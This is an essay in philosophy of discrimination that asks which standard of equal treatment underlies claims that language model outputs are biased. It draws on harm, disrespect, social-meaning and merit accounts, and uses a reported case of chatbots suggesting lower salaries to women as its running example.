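# Standards of equal treatment for judging bias in language model outputs

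## Why every finding of bias needs a standard of equal treatment

To call a language model's output biased is to say that it departs from some standard of equal treatment, a rule about which differences between people may affect how one treats them. A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, fragment by fragment, by estimating what is likely to come next. Developers first train it on huge collections of writing, which Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, describes as ranging from laws and philosophical arguments to fiction, journalism and ordinary conversation. They then adjust it, often using people's ratings of its answers, until it follows instructions well. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on such models, and an employer can use the same models to sort job applications.

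Suppose an employer asks a model to rank two applicants for a job. Daniel has eight years of relevant experience, Maria has six, and their applications are otherwise much the same. The model ranks Daniel first. If the standard is qualifications, and experience makes people better at this job, the ranking is correct. If the standard is that the model should be indifferent to sex, checking it requires a second ranking with the names swapped and everything else unchanged. If the application with eight years of experience still comes first, now under Maria's name, the model meets that standard too.

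But across a thousand such pairs, the model might rank the man first seven hundred times because the men who apply have, on average, had longer careers. Anyone who thinks the sexes should come out about even will call that biased. If the trade refused to take on women until recently, someone who wants hiring to repair past exclusion will object even to the single ranking of Daniel over Maria, since her missing two years may be a result of that exclusion. All these critics and the model's defenders could agree on every fact about Daniel, Maria and the model, and still disagree about whether the model is biased.

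Neuman adds need and expected welfare to the possible baselines, and argues that every allegation of bias depends on some conception of justice. That seems right for complaints about how models treat people, though "bias" also has older uses that don't imply a complaint.

### Bias as a description and bias as an accusation

"Bias" originally meant a slant. According to *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025), the word came from Old French and entered English through the game of bowls, where it referred to the uneven weighting that makes a ball curve. Statisticians later used it for the gap between an estimate's expected value and the true value. Neither use implies wrongdoing. Friedman and Nissenbaum introduced that implication to computing in 1996, when they applied the word to systems that "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some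 people in favour of others.

Danks and London want to return to a neutral sense of "bias", defining it as deviation from a standard, whether statistical, moral or legal. On that definition, some biases are harmless and some are useful, as when a designer skews a system on purpose to offset a social prejudice. Edenberg and Wood (2023), who discuss this view at length in *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias*, think it is dangerous. If any departure from any standard is a bias, no system will ever be free of bias, and a company that would rather do nothing can dismiss the demand for unbiased software as impossible to meet.

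The danger is real, but it seems to come less from the neutral sense than from leaving the standard unnamed. A company can dismiss the statement that its model is biased more easily than the statement that its model ranks women below men with the same record. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and treat a description as an accusation. Saying that men came first in 700 of 1,000 pairs only describes a departure from even results. It becomes an accusation when someone argues that the results ought to be even. Neuman gives other cases where the description may be accurate but the accusation unjustified. A model may treat two groups differently because their circumstances differ, or look politically slanted because it rejects a falsehood.

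### Decisions, descriptions and service

The standards that could apply depend on what the model produces. Sometimes it makes or shapes a decision about a person, as with the two applicants. The typical harm in these cases is the loss of a job, a loan or some other good, which researchers call an allocative harm. Edenberg and Wood use an example from the scholar Kate Crawford, in which a woman receives a lower credit limit than her husband although they share a financial history.

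At other times a model describes the world, in an encyclopaedia-style answer, a summary or a story. Nobody gains or loses a job because of this text, but it may demean a group, leave it out or treat another group as the norm, as when men are called "athletes" and women "female athletes". These are representational harms. "Choose the best qualified" can't be used to judge such text. For a paragraph about nurses, the competing standards are more like accuracy, which would mean reflecting the proportion of nurses who are women, and avoiding stereotypes, which might mean departing from that proportion.

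A model may also serve some users worse than others. It may answer less well in one dialect than in another, or give a worse explanation to a user who mentions her religion. Ghosh and Wilson report a classification that counts poor quality of service as a representational harm. Keeping the two separate is clearer, because a user who gets bad help has a complaint even if the model has depicted nobody badly.

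A standard of equal treatment is easiest to find for decisions, where a law or a benchmark often provides one. In *From Bias to Positionality*, Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) argue that the general use of language models has no such standard, because there is no decision to audit and no alternative output to compare. They prefer to ask what position a model's text comes from. Their argument is reasonable for novels and essays, but it looks too strong when a model is answering users' questions, since a tester can send the same question on behalf of two different users and compare the answers. The tester still has to say which differences between the answers would be objectionable.

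### Whether equality can supply the standard by itself

The maxim that one should treat like cases alike goes back to Aristotle. The legal scholar Peter Westen argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982) that it has no content of its own. If he is right, appealing to equality does not remove the need to choose a standard.

Westen argues that because no two people are alike in every respect, "alike" must mean alike in the respects that matter. The maxim "treat like cases alike" does not specify those respects, so we need a separate rule to identify them, such as "rank applicants by relevant experience". Treatments, too, count as alike or different only by reference to a rule. But an employer who has that rule already knows to rank Daniel first because he has more experience, and adding the maxim gives the employer no further instruction. Burton's *Comment On "Empty Ideas"* quotes a formulation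 of this point, that statements about equality "necessarily collapse into" simpler statements about rights. Westen thought the extra step worse than useless, because people come to believe they have learned something from equality when an unstated rule has determined the answer.

Kaufman (2005), in *Rhetorical Questions Concerning Justice and Equality in Educational Opportunities*, applies the argument to American school cases. In *Sweatt v. Painter* (1950), the US Supreme Court held that a state could not bar a Black applicant from an all-white law school. The maxim could not have decided the case, because defenders of the exclusion could say that the applicants were not alike. The Court had to decide whether race may make a difference to admission, and that required a view of which injuries people have a right to be free from.

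Even calling two candidates "equally qualified" involves choosing how precisely to compare them. *The Substance of Equality* (Waldron, 1991), a review of Westen's later book on the subject, gives the example of two objects weighing 15.71 and 16.01 ounces. A laboratory balance shows different weights, while a grocer's scale shows a pound for both. Similarly, if a model scores Daniel at 82 and Maria at 81, whether they count as equally qualified depends on how much precision the employer's purpose requires.

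Chemerinsky (1983), in *In Defense of Equality*, replied that Westen had proved only the obvious point that equality by itself is insufficient. An insufficient idea can still have meaning. For Chemerinsky, equality is the only concept by which we recognize that it matters when people are treated differently. Without it, an employer who favors men would not have to give anyone a reason.

Westen rejected this in *The Meaning of Equality in Law, Science, Math, and Morals* (1983), arguing that the emptiness lies in the meaning of equality itself. As Kaufman reports his position, the maxim contains no preference for like treatment, because its other half is an equally strong requirement to treat unlike cases differently. An employer who gives two very different applicants the same score has as much to explain as one who gives similar applicants different scores. Waldron illustrates the difficulty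 with four children and a wrecked playroom. Three are plainly guilty, and the evidence about the fourth is mixed. The parent would punish the fourth child under a presumption of equal treatment but not under a presumption of innocence, and the idea of equality gives no basis for choosing between the two presumptions.

Westen has the stronger argument about the maxim itself. Treating everyone the same is also a poor goal on its own. Waldron repeats an example that Westen borrowed from the philosopher William Frankena, in which a ruler boils his subjects in oil and then jumps in himself. The ruler treats no one unequally, and neither would a model that insulted every user.

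Waldron's own objection is harder to answer, because it concerns how people choose the rule. He describes how, during the Iraqi missile attacks of 1991, the Israeli government issued gas masks to citizens and not to residents of the occupied territories, on the ground that there were too few for everyone. A rule that favours rescue workers would still serve the people who go without masks, since they too may need rescuing. A rule that favours the most vulnerable would also serve them, in another way. If people without a sealed room face a fifty per cent chance of harm and everyone else ten per cent, giving masks to the first group brings the risks closer together. A rule that favours citizens does nothing for non-citizens. Waldron concludes that people can use a deeper principle, equal concern for everyone's interests, to exclude some rules, even though they cannot use it to choose among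 all those that remain.

Westen, like the philosopher Joseph Raz, answers that "equal" is redundant here too, because people simply have a right to concern. Waldron partly concedes the point about wording, but he keeps "equality" to reject a long history of ranking human beings by race, sex and birth. The wording makes little difference when judging a model. Equal concern would rule out a hiring rule that ignored women's interests altogether, but it would not decide among standards based on qualifications, indifference to sex, group results or repair of past wrongs. The defenders of each can say that they give everyone's interests the same weight. Choosing among them takes further argument about what jobs are for and what past wrongs require.

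### Direct and indirect discrimination

Much of that argument concerns discrimination. Under the generic definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination*, something discriminates against a person if and only if it disadvantages them because of a trait they have. Each part of this definition needs careful reading.

The disadvantage can be limited to one situation. A woman whose employer fires her for being a woman has suffered discrimination even if she finds a better-paid job the next week. A definition that allowed any trait would cover a restaurant that turns away Scorpios, so many philosophers look for traits that shape how people deal with one another across many areas of life, as race, sex and religion do and eye colour does not. A protected trait is a trait of this kind on which law or morality restricts unequal treatment. Age and disability are also standard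 examples. The person need not actually have the trait. An employer who rejects an applicant because he wrongly believes the applicant is a woman still discriminates on grounds of sex, and a model that draws the wrong conclusion from a first name could discriminate in the same way.

"Because of" is the hardest part to interpret. On one reading, the trait must be among the reasons the person acted, which is awkward to apply to software. On another, the trait must have caused the disadvantage, and the usual test is whether the disadvantage would have occurred without the trait. Swapping the names on Daniel's and Maria's files applies this second test, so no one has to settle whether a model has motives.

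The causal reading also covers rules that never mention the trait. Suppose an employer dismisses everyone shorter than 5 feet 10 inches without considering anyone's sex. More women than men lose their jobs, because women are shorter on average. This is indirect discrimination, in which the employer disadvantages people with a trait through a rule that does not refer to it. If the employer had dismissed them because he took them to be women, the discrimination would have been direct. The rough equivalents in American law are disparate impact for indirect discrimination and disparate treatment for direct discrimination.

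Both direct and indirect discrimination can be deliberate or unintended. An employer who dislikes women may choose the height rule as a disguise, which makes the indirect discrimination deliberate, and an employer with an unconscious prejudice may discriminate directly without meaning to. A model that marks down gaps in employment could disadvantage women indirectly without any reference to sex in its instructions or output. Cases are hardest to classify when a sign matches the trait perfectly. If every woman were under the height limit and every man above it, the rule would exclude exactly the same people as an open ban on women. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites two philosophers who treat such cases as a separate category.

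A height rule may also have a good reason behind it, such as a fire service's need for tall staff. Some philosophers say such a rule is not indirectly discriminatory, while others say it is discriminatory but justified. The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson would use the word "discrimination" only for the direct kind. He argues that a broader use would cover too much, including a state's failure to spend more on schools, because marginalised pupils are harmed most by it.

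Westen's argument closely fits the height rule for police recruits that Waldron discusses. According to Waldron, Westen holds that people who complain of the rule's disparate impact are saying that height is the wrong measure of who should join the police, not disputing what equal treatment means. Waldron agrees that the real dispute is about the measure, and adds that equal concern limits what may count as a defence of it. A police force might argue that tall officers do the job better, but not that the rule flatters men's image of themselves, because that purpose ignores women's interests.

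The generic definition of discrimination is morally neutral, although in ordinary speech the word usually suggests wrongdoing. Philosophers differ on what makes discrimination wrong, with some pointing to harm, others to disrespect, and others to the message that an act conveys.

### What researchers have meant by bias

Researchers on language technology have often measured bias without saying what was wrong with it. Blodgett and colleagues surveyed 146 papers in 2020 and found that most "fail to engage critically with what constitutes 'bias' in the first place" (quoted in Edenberg and Wood). These papers relied on unstated assumptions about what made a system harmful, to whom, and why. The survey came with a checklist of questions for defining bias and has more than 1,400 citations.

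Researchers have been slower to follow the 2020 survey's advice. Ghosh and Wilson reviewed 189 papers from ten years of leading conferences and found that 155 of them, or 82%, offered no working definition of bias beyond a mathematical or technical one. Their abstract puts 94 of the 155 in the five years after the survey, but their introduction gives 74 of 136, so the split by date is uncertain. Neither count shows whether the share of papers without such a definition has fallen, because research on the subject grew steeply in the same years.

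A mathematical definition of bias contains a standard. A researcher who measures how much more strongly a model links "nurse" with "she" than with "he" has adopted equal association as the benchmark, perhaps without noticing. But the reader has no reason to prefer that benchmark to association in proportion to the actual workforce. Such cases are common, as 37 of the 189 papers were about gender and occupations.

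Publications from 2026 repeat the complaint. *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (2026) finds that how AI researchers characterise bias is still too poorly understood. Murray-Rust and colleagues say that people who use the word "bias" leave a "relative to" unstated, but they rely on Ghosh and Wilson's 82% for the scale of the problem and offer no count of their own.

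The most encouraging figures come from a narrower field, research on how language systems handle different cultures. *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (2025) reviewed this research and found that 75% of the papers defined bias concretely, but only 45% gave clear moral reasons for their definition. The review's percentages are all multiples of five, as they would be if it covered about twenty papers, so they are a rough guide at best.

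## What makes discrimination on protected traits wrong

Moral philosophers have tried to explain why discrimination is wrong, which much research on bias does not do. Nearly all of them condemn an employer who refuses to hire women, but, as Thomsen observes in *No Disrespect*, they disagree about why the refusal is bad. The explanation could be harm, disrespect or the message the act sends, and which one is right matters for language models. A model plainly affects people, but it is doubtful that it regards anyone in any way, so the same output could be seriously wrong on one explanation and not wrong on another.

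The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses two cases to test the explanations of why discrimination is wrong. In Termination, an employer fires a woman because he dislikes women. In Harmless Termination, he fires her for the same reason, but she moves to a better-paid job, he convincingly cites poor performance, nobody ever discovers his real reason, and the firing does not worsen the position of women in general. Many people still feel that he has wronged her.

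Salary advice from language models is a comparable case. According to FlowingData's *Salary negotiation bias from chatbots* (2025), Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues asked five models for help with negotiations and got lower salary suggestions for women than for men. The Next Web's *ChatGPT advises women to ask for lower salaries, study finds* (2025) reports that the user profiles differed only in sex. In one example, ChatGPT advised a woman to ask for $280,000 and a man with the same record to ask for $400,000. One pair does not show how often a model does this, and developers have since released newer models. The example is still useful because the difference in treatment is obvious, while the motive, if there is one, is hard to find.

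### Harm to people who are already badly off

On a justice-based account, discrimination is wrong because it creates or deepens an unjust distribution, or because it denies people something that justice entitles them to. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen and Richard Arneson defend a version based on harm. In their view, making someone's life go worse is bad, and it is worse still when the person is already badly off and does not deserve to be. Discrimination is wrong when, and because, it does this kind of harm. Discrimination on traits such as race and sex usually harms members of disadvantaged groups in this way, partly through the act itself and partly because many similar acts, each with a tiny effect, together keep those groups behind.

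This account easily explains why the firing is wrong. The woman loses her job and may feel humiliated, and the firing does a little to keep women in a worse position. The salary advice also harms a woman who follows it, since she may earn much less than an equally qualified man. But someone negotiating at that level is not badly off, so on this account her complaint has less weight than a cleaner's would if the model lowered the cleaner's suggested salary by a few hundred dollars.

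The account has more trouble explaining how one act can be wrong because of a social pattern. A single firing makes almost no difference to the position of women in society. Lippert-Rasmussen (2020), in *Moreau on Discrimination*, illustrates the difference between a bad pattern and a wrongful act with his own flight to a workshop in Toronto, which has virtually no effect on global warming. Social patterns may also be the responsibility of the state rather than of private citizens. Both objections are weaker when applied to the developer of a popular chatbot, whose decisions about one model can change the advice millions of people receive.

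Harmless Termination is the obvious counterexample to harm-based accounts, since the firing seems wrong even though it does the woman no harm. Lippert-Rasmussen answers that the employer has shown a bad character but done nothing impermissible. One could also reply that the woman did lose the job, even if her life went better overall. But discrimination by definition involves a disadvantage of this sort, so this reply would make all discrimination wrong to some degree. *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* (2020) gives a case where that seems mistaken, the refusal of a driving licence to someone with a visual disability. The philosopher Shu Ishida suggests instead that the firing frustrates the woman's reasonable preference not to suffer discrimination. He must then explain why the preference is reasonable, and appealing to the harm of discrimination would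 make his argument circular.

Arneson's reply suits language models better. On his account, discrimination may be wrong because it breaks a rule that reduces overall harm when people follow it, even if a particular breach does no damage. A user who dismisses the $280,000 figure and asks for $400,000 has lost nothing. But the developer cannot know in advance which users will dismiss it, and the developer's choices shape the model's behaviour for all of them, so it makes sense to judge the developer's policy rather than each answer.

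### Lost opportunities and claims of merit

Other justice-based accounts are about opportunities rather than well-being. Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, cites Shlomi Segall for the view that only a direct appeal to equality can explain everything that is wrong with discrimination. Segall means equality of opportunity. On this view, it is unjust for some people to have worse opportunities than others when they are not responsible for the difference, and discrimination is bad because it creates such differences.

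This account handles Harmless Termination somewhat better. The woman lost an opportunity that a man in her place would have kept, whether or not she did well afterwards. But if we add up all her opportunities, she may have as many as before, and then Segall faces the same difficulty as Arneson. The account also covers the salary advice if worse advice counts as a worse opportunity to earn.

Segregation is a harder test for Segall's view. A state could in principle give two races separate schools of equal quality. The pupils would have equal opportunities, but the state would still seem to be doing something wrong. A defender of the view can reply that separate schools have rarely been equal in practice, and that a school's standing in society is part of what it offers its pupils. This reply is plausible for schools, but less convincing for a chatbot that gives men and women equally useful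 advice while talking down to the women.

Alan Goldman, in *Justice and Reverse Discrimination* (1979), starts from merit, roughly the qualities that make someone good at a job. On his view, the most competent applicant has a claim to the position, and an employer who rejects her because of her sex violates that claim, since sex has no bearing on competence. If the woman in Termination was doing her job well, the employer has wronged her, whatever her next salary is. If an employer uses a model to set pay offers, the reasoning applies directly to the gap between $280,000 and $400,000, because the two records are the same. It applies less directly when the woman asks for advice herself, because nobody is awarding her anything at that point, though she can still complain that the adviser has undervalued her record.

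Goldman's merit account is too broad. An employer who hires his nephew over a better applicant violates the same claim as one who hires a man over a better woman, yet nepotism seems a different and usually lesser wrong. Goldman's defenders can accept that both employers violate the claim and add that sex discrimination also does wider damage, but they would then need a second account to explain the difference. The merit account also does not explain why it is wrong for an employer to always pick the man when a man and a woman are equally qualified, unless the claim is to a fair procedure as well as to the job.

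### Failing to take someone's interests seriously

According to disrespect accounts, discrimination is wrong because of how the discriminator considers the victim, regardless of the consequences. Larry Alexander proposed in 1992 that discrimination is wrong when someone acts on a false judgment that the victim has lower moral worth, a view he has since abandoned. Benjamin Eidelson's later version requires no such judgment. He holds that respecting people as equals means valuing their interests equally unless there is good reason to discount them, so an employer who never thinks about women's interests fails to respect them as equals just as much as one who despises women.

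Thomsen argues against the disrespect account, but also gives the most exact statement of it. A discriminator is disrespectful if she discounts the reasons that come from the victim's moral status more heavily than those that come from other people's. Suppose the interests of a male and a female applicant each deserve a weight of 10. One employer gives the woman's interests 5 and the man's 10, while another gives the woman's 10 and the man's 20. Both are disrespectful, even though the second gives the woman's interests their full weight, because each gives her interests less weight than the man's relative to what they deserve. A firefighter who saves a baby before a parrot is not disrespectful if he gives each the weight it deserves.

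The account's main advantage over the harm account is that it easily explains why both firings are wrong. In both Termination and Harmless Termination, the employer treats a woman's sex as a reason to discount her interests, when it is not one.

Lippert-Rasmussen objects with an example in which animals and humans have equal moral status, and two scientists perform the same painful experiments on animals. One believes, wrongly but on good evidence, that animals have lower status. The other knows that they are equals. Only the first has the disrespectful belief, but if either acts worse, it seems to be the second. Eidelson replies that both give too little weight to the animals' interests, and that the second also shows contempt. Lippert-Rasmussen answers with another pair, Red and White, who both experiment on people to fit in with their colleagues. Both wrongly believe that members of the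 York family have lower status than Lancasters. Red experiments on Yorks and White on Lancasters. Only White acts with contempt by Eidelson's definition, yet it is unclear that White acts any worse than Red.

Thomsen argues instead that disrespect in such cases may show that someone has a bad character or deserves blame without making the act itself impermissible. Thomas Scanlon made the general point that people can do permissible things for poor reasons, as when someone rescues a drowning swimmer in the hope of a reward. If the same is true of Harmless Termination, our reaction to the case is a judgment of the employer and doesn't show that the firing was impermissible. Scanlon made an exception for discrimination, which has some appeal. Employers may fire people for many reasons, so a sexist reason can plausibly make an otherwise permissible firing impermissible. Still, Thomsen seems right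 that the case cannot settle the matter, because both interpretations fit it equally well.

### Acts that demean

Deborah Hellman holds that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people. An act demeans someone if it expresses that they have lower moral status and the person performing it has enough power or standing to put them down. What the act expresses depends on history and convention, not on the intentions of the person who performs it or the feelings of the person it affects. Men have long kept women out of good jobs because of their sex, so firing a woman for her sex demeans her. Firing her for the number of syllables in her surname would be bizarre, but it would not express that she has lower moral status.

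Hellman's account is less clear about Harmless Termination, where nobody knows that the woman's sex played a part in her firing. To the public, the firing looks like an ordinary response to poor work. Hellman could say that its meaning depends on how a fully informed observer would interpret it. The same problem arises with salary advice when the woman is given a figure of $280,000 and the man $400,000, and neither sees the other's. The demeaning comparison appears only when a tester puts the two answers side by side.

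Eidelson doubts that social meaning matters in its own right. A tourist might unknowingly use a word that is a slur in the local language. If the word hurts nobody and he is not to blame for his ignorance, it is hard to say what he did wrong. If it does hurt someone, or he should have known better, then harm or disrespect explains the wrong. Andrea Sangiovanni replies that some harms exist only because of what an act expresses. When an employer holds a woman's sex against her, he deprives her of his recognition, and one cannot describe that loss without mentioning the act's meaning. Sophia Moreau raises a separate problem about power. A male student can demean a female classmate by excluding her from a study group because of her sex, even though he has no authority over her.

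Yun, Wagner and Heilinger (2024), in *It is not About Bias but Discrimination*, apply Hellman's account to language models. They argue that bias can be wrong regardless of its consequences, and object that biased models are often criticised only for their consequences. On their view, a model that produced more cat lovers than dog lovers would be skewed without wronging anyone. They also hold that a model might demean people even if it were factually accurate.

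Their example comes from Lucy and Bamman, who gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, single sentences about characters from 402 contemporary English novels and other fiction books and had it continue the stories. The stories more often associated female characters with family, emotions and body parts, and male characters with politics, war, sports and crime. Descriptions of women focused more on appearance, and descriptions of men more on power. Adding words about power to the prompts for female characters did not remove the pattern.

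Yun and colleagues interpret these associations as expressing a lower status for women, citing feminist work on how a focus on women's bodies treats them as less than full agents. That is a reasonable interpretation of the whole pattern, but no reader sees all of it, and a single story about a worried mother need not demean anyone. Their argument about power is weaker. They point out that organisations use language models in debt collection, education and the military, where the models can affect people's lives, but a debt collector's power over debtors does not give authority to a piece of fiction. Yun and colleagues also say the test of power is whether a model can turn its bias into "real harm", which brings back some of the concern with consequences they wanted to avoid.

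Hellman's account seems to fit the salary case better than the stories, at least when an employer uses the figure. The employer has power over the applicant, and employers have a well-known history of paying women less for the same work. When a woman consults a chatbot privately, how well the account fits depends on whether she treats the chatbot as an authority on what she is worth.

### Moreau's three ways of failing to treat people as equals

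Moreau thinks the search for one explanation is a mistake. She argues that wrongful discrimination always fails to treat someone as an equal, but that this failure can take at least three forms. Discrimination may help to keep a social group subordinate, with less power and credibility than others and more than its share of censure. It may violate a person's right to deliberative freedom, the freedom to make choices about one's life without always having to weigh one's sex or race as a disadvantage. Or it may deny someone a basic good, something a person needs to be, and be seen as, a full and equal participant in society.

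Termination could be wrong in all three ways. Harmless Termination is harder for Moreau to explain, because the woman has a better job, nobody knows the motive, and the firing doesn't change the position of women. Moreau may do best to say that the woman lost something because of her sex, even though she never found out. She could also add another kind of wrong, since she doesn't claim that her list is complete.

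The salary advice closely resembles a case that Lippert-Rasmussen devised against Moreau's earlier work. Women can enter all the occupations men can, but each pays women 10 per cent less. A male officer earns $100,000 and a female officer $90,000, while a male lawyer earns $200,000 and a female lawyer $180,000. The discrimination is clearly wrong, but it gives a woman no reason to prefer one job to another, because it reduces the value of all of them by the same share. Moreau replies that being a woman will still "hang over" her as she chooses. Lippert-Rasmussen objects that this describes how a woman might contemplate her life, perhaps on her deathbed, and not a limit on her ability to decide how to live it.

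Moreau would find it even harder to describe the wrong as a limit on deliberation if a model reduced every woman's figure by the same proportion, because the women would not know about the reduction and so would not have it in mind when making decisions. Subordination explains the wrong more convincingly, because the model would be helping to keep women's pay down. Several critics, including Hellman, suspect that, in general, lost freedom and missing goods amount to wrongful discrimination only when they are part of a wider pattern of subordination.

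Lippert-Rasmussen also doubts that Moreau's view is much more pluralist than his own. If her three ways of treating people as unequal count as three explanations, he argues, then the three elements of his view (welfare, priority for the badly off and desert) should too. For someone testing a model, whether a view is called pluralist matters less than the fact that one output can give people different grounds for complaint. A user may lose money by following the advice, and women who never use the chatbot may also lose if it helps make lower pay look normal.

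### Whether a system without motives can discriminate

A language model might have no motives, which poses the greatest difficulty for accounts based on disrespect. It makes no difference to the harm account, because losing pay harms a person whatever the motive. It also matters little for Segall's or Goldman's accounts. Hellman does not locate the meaning of an act in anyone's mind, but her account does require someone with the power to demean.

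Binns considers the view that discrimination is wrong because of the discriminator's animosity or contempt. If wrongful discrimination requires such mental states and software cannot have them, software cannot wrongfully discriminate. People who hold this view can still blame developers who build prejudice into a system or carelessly ignore its effects, and people whose prejudiced judgments went into the training data. Binns treats these as special cases and concludes that accounts based on mental states do not apply naturally to algorithms.

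The special cases cover much of the salary example. A developer that knows its model gives women lower figures and decides the problem can wait has arguably given women's interests too little weight. So has an employer who sets pay with the model and never checks the results. Moreau describes indirect discrimination as a kind of negligence in which someone fails to treat other people's interests as equally important. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre also appeals to negligence, together with structural disadvantage, in *When Do Unequal Results Amount to Wrongful Indirect Discrimination?* (2025). But if a developer tests its model carefully and misses the gap through no fault of its own, and disrespect is the only wrong, then the woman who followed the $280,000 advice has no complaint against anyone, which is hard to accept.

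On Eidelson's version, disrespect requires no hostility, only a failure to give someone's interests their proper weight. This suggests testing whether a model's outputs respond to women's interests as strongly as to men's. For example, if a user mentions a large debt, the test could check whether the model raises a woman's target salary by as much as a man's. A consistent difference would resemble the unequal discounting in Thomsen's definition. However, disrespect seems to require an agent who ought to be weighing interests, and it is unclear whether a language model is one. A thermostat also fails to give anyone's interests their proper weight, but nobody would call it disrespectful. A description of how the model responds to these interests can still be accurate, whether or not "disrespect" is the right word for it.

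Part of Eidelson's theory concerns autonomy rather than interests, and it is easier to apply to software. It says that people should give reasonable weight to the available evidence about how someone has chosen to live. *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* turns this into a condition on predictions, under which a generalisation is wrongful if it gives such evidence too little weight. Suppose a woman tells the chatbot that she has negotiated four large raises. If the model still lowers her figure because women on average ask for less, it fails the condition, and we can judge this without looking for a motive.

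The condition must not rule out all generalisation, because all prediction treats people partly as members of a class. As Binns explains, an employer who replaces a generalisation about smokers with an aptitude test is still generalising, now from test scores to performance at work. The complaint about the salary advice must therefore be that the model relied on the average for women when it had better evidence about this woman.

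People's outrage may not be a good guide to how wrong discrimination is. *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* compares reactions to sex discrimination at Walmart and to an Amazon recruiting algorithm that discriminated against women. It suggests that people feel less outrage at algorithms because they see them as less prejudiced than humans. Less outrage is reasonable if outrage is a way of blaming someone, but it doesn't mean that the rejected applicants had less to complain about.

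Discrimination may not legally require a motive. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts and Binns, 2024) reports a growing view that the European Union's ban on direct discrimination can apply to algorithms. This matters because defendants generally cannot justify direct discrimination, whereas they can try to justify indirect discrimination.

### Whether advantaged groups can be victims

In the reverse example, the model advises the woman to ask for $400,000 and the man to ask for $280,000. Philosophers disagree about whether the man has suffered discrimination. He has if the trait only needs to be socially important, as sex is, but not if discrimination must by definition target a disadvantaged group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this restriction is unusual among definitions, although many people think first of women or racial minorities when they hear the word "discrimination".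 Lippert-Rasmussen says that privileged people can suffer discrimination too.

On Goldman's account, the man has been wronged in the same way as the woman, because his record is as good as hers. Eidelson would also say he was wronged if someone had discounted his interests because of his sex. Garrett Cullity and Daniel Wodak defend a narrower disrespect account, in which bad attitudes make an act wrong when the victim belongs to a marginalised group. Hellman's account also applies unequally to men and women in practice, because a low figure for a man does not draw on a history of treating men as inferior.

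The harm account seems to cover members of advantaged groups, although it is often said to exclude them because it gives priority to the badly off. A man with a poorly paid job is badly off even if men in general are not, and bad advice can hurt him as much as anyone. The account does imply that a model that recommends lower pay for men will usually do less total harm than one that does so for women, because it is less likely to deepen an existing inequality.

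Indirect discrimination is more one-sided than direct discrimination because, on the prevailing view, a neutral rule discriminates indirectly only if the disadvantage it causes is connected with past direct discrimination against the same group. Hellman explains this by arguing that such a rule compounds an earlier injustice. For instance, an employer who bases salaries on previous pay carries forward any past underpayment of women. If a neutral rule happened to leave men with lower offers, there would usually be no comparable injustice to compound.

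"Symmetry" can also refer to how holding one person back compares with giving another a boost. *Re-formalization of Individual Fairness* (2023) quotes Lippert-Rasmussen as saying that the harm account treats discriminating against and in favour of someone symmetrically, while the disrespect account does not. If $280,000 was a sensible figure and the model gave the man an inflated figure of $400,000, the woman received good advice, and it is harder to say that the model harmed her. But by Thomsen's definition, someone who gives men's interests too much weight still disrespects women.

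A test should therefore count a preference for a disadvantaged group as a difference in treatment and leave open whether it is wrong, including whether it may ever be justified between equally qualified candidates. The results must also show the direction of the difference. If a model suggests $10,000 too little to 500 women and $10,000 too much to another 500, the average error is zero, although it has misadvised all of them. Averaging the sizes of the errors shows that the advice was wrong but not in which direction, so an evaluator needs both averages.

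### What an evaluator should measure

On the harm account, an evaluator who finds a gap between two suggested salaries also needs to know how many people follow the advice, how much they lose by it and how well off they were. If a model suggests $5,000 too little to women, and one woman in ten ends up with that much less pay, the women who ask lose $500 on average. The same loss may be minor for a surgeon and serious for a cleaner. The salary study, as quoted by FlowingData, recommends the pay gap as a measure of bias, partly because it revealed much more bias than tests based on academic subjects. The measure suits the harm account because tests on academic subjects reveal little about what users could lose.

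On Segall's account, an evaluator would look beyond salaries to the range of options a model presents, because a model could suggest the same pay to everyone for a given job and still steer women towards jobs that pay less. On Goldman's account, the evaluator would hold a person's record fixed and check whether anything unrelated to competence, such as sex or a family connection to the boss, changes the result.

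Establishing disrespect requires evidence about both the model and the people responsible for it. To test the model, an evaluator can vary the strength of a user's need or the evidence of past achievements and see whether the output responds equally for men and women. Evidence about the people responsible includes which tests the developer ran, what the results were, and how long the developer took to act. These records may be the only way to show negligence, and outsiders seldom have access to them.

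Social meaning is the hardest to measure, because the size of a gap between groups doesn't show whether a message is demeaning. A chatbot that gives a woman the right salary figure and then congratulates her on being good with numbers "for a woman" would pass a test of pay but fail Hellman's. Evaluators need readers who know how people have used such language, and should expect them to disagree sometimes. To apply Moreau's account, evaluators would combine these readers' judgments with evidence about lost opportunities and the position of women as a group. They should report the results separately, because fair salary figures don't make up for demeaning remarks, even partly.

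## What merit is and when it justifies choosing one person over another

Merit is the set of qualities that make a person good at what a position or reward is for. Goldman bases his account of discrimination on it, and employers rely on it when they ask a language model to put the best candidates first. Under this standard of equal treatment, only differences in merit may affect the outcome. But people who agree that the best candidate should win may still disagree about which qualities count and whether the winner deserves to win.

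### Merit, desert, effort and results

Which qualities count as merit depends on what is being given out. Aristotle argued that among equally good flute players, the better-born have no claim to better flutes, because the best instrument should go to the best player. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meritocracy* (2023) quotes this passage and adds that Einstein had no merit in a conversation about great baseball players. Thomas Mulligan, who wrote the entry, is one of the few philosophers who think that economic justice consists entirely in rewarding merit.

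Aristotle also explained how much each person should get. Proportional equality requires the same ratio of reward to merit for everyone. Suppose three people share 100 units of some good, and A and B each have a merit of 1 while C has a merit of 2. The total merit is 4, so each point brings 25 units. A and B get 25 each and C gets 50. Equal shares would be just only if all three had equal merit.

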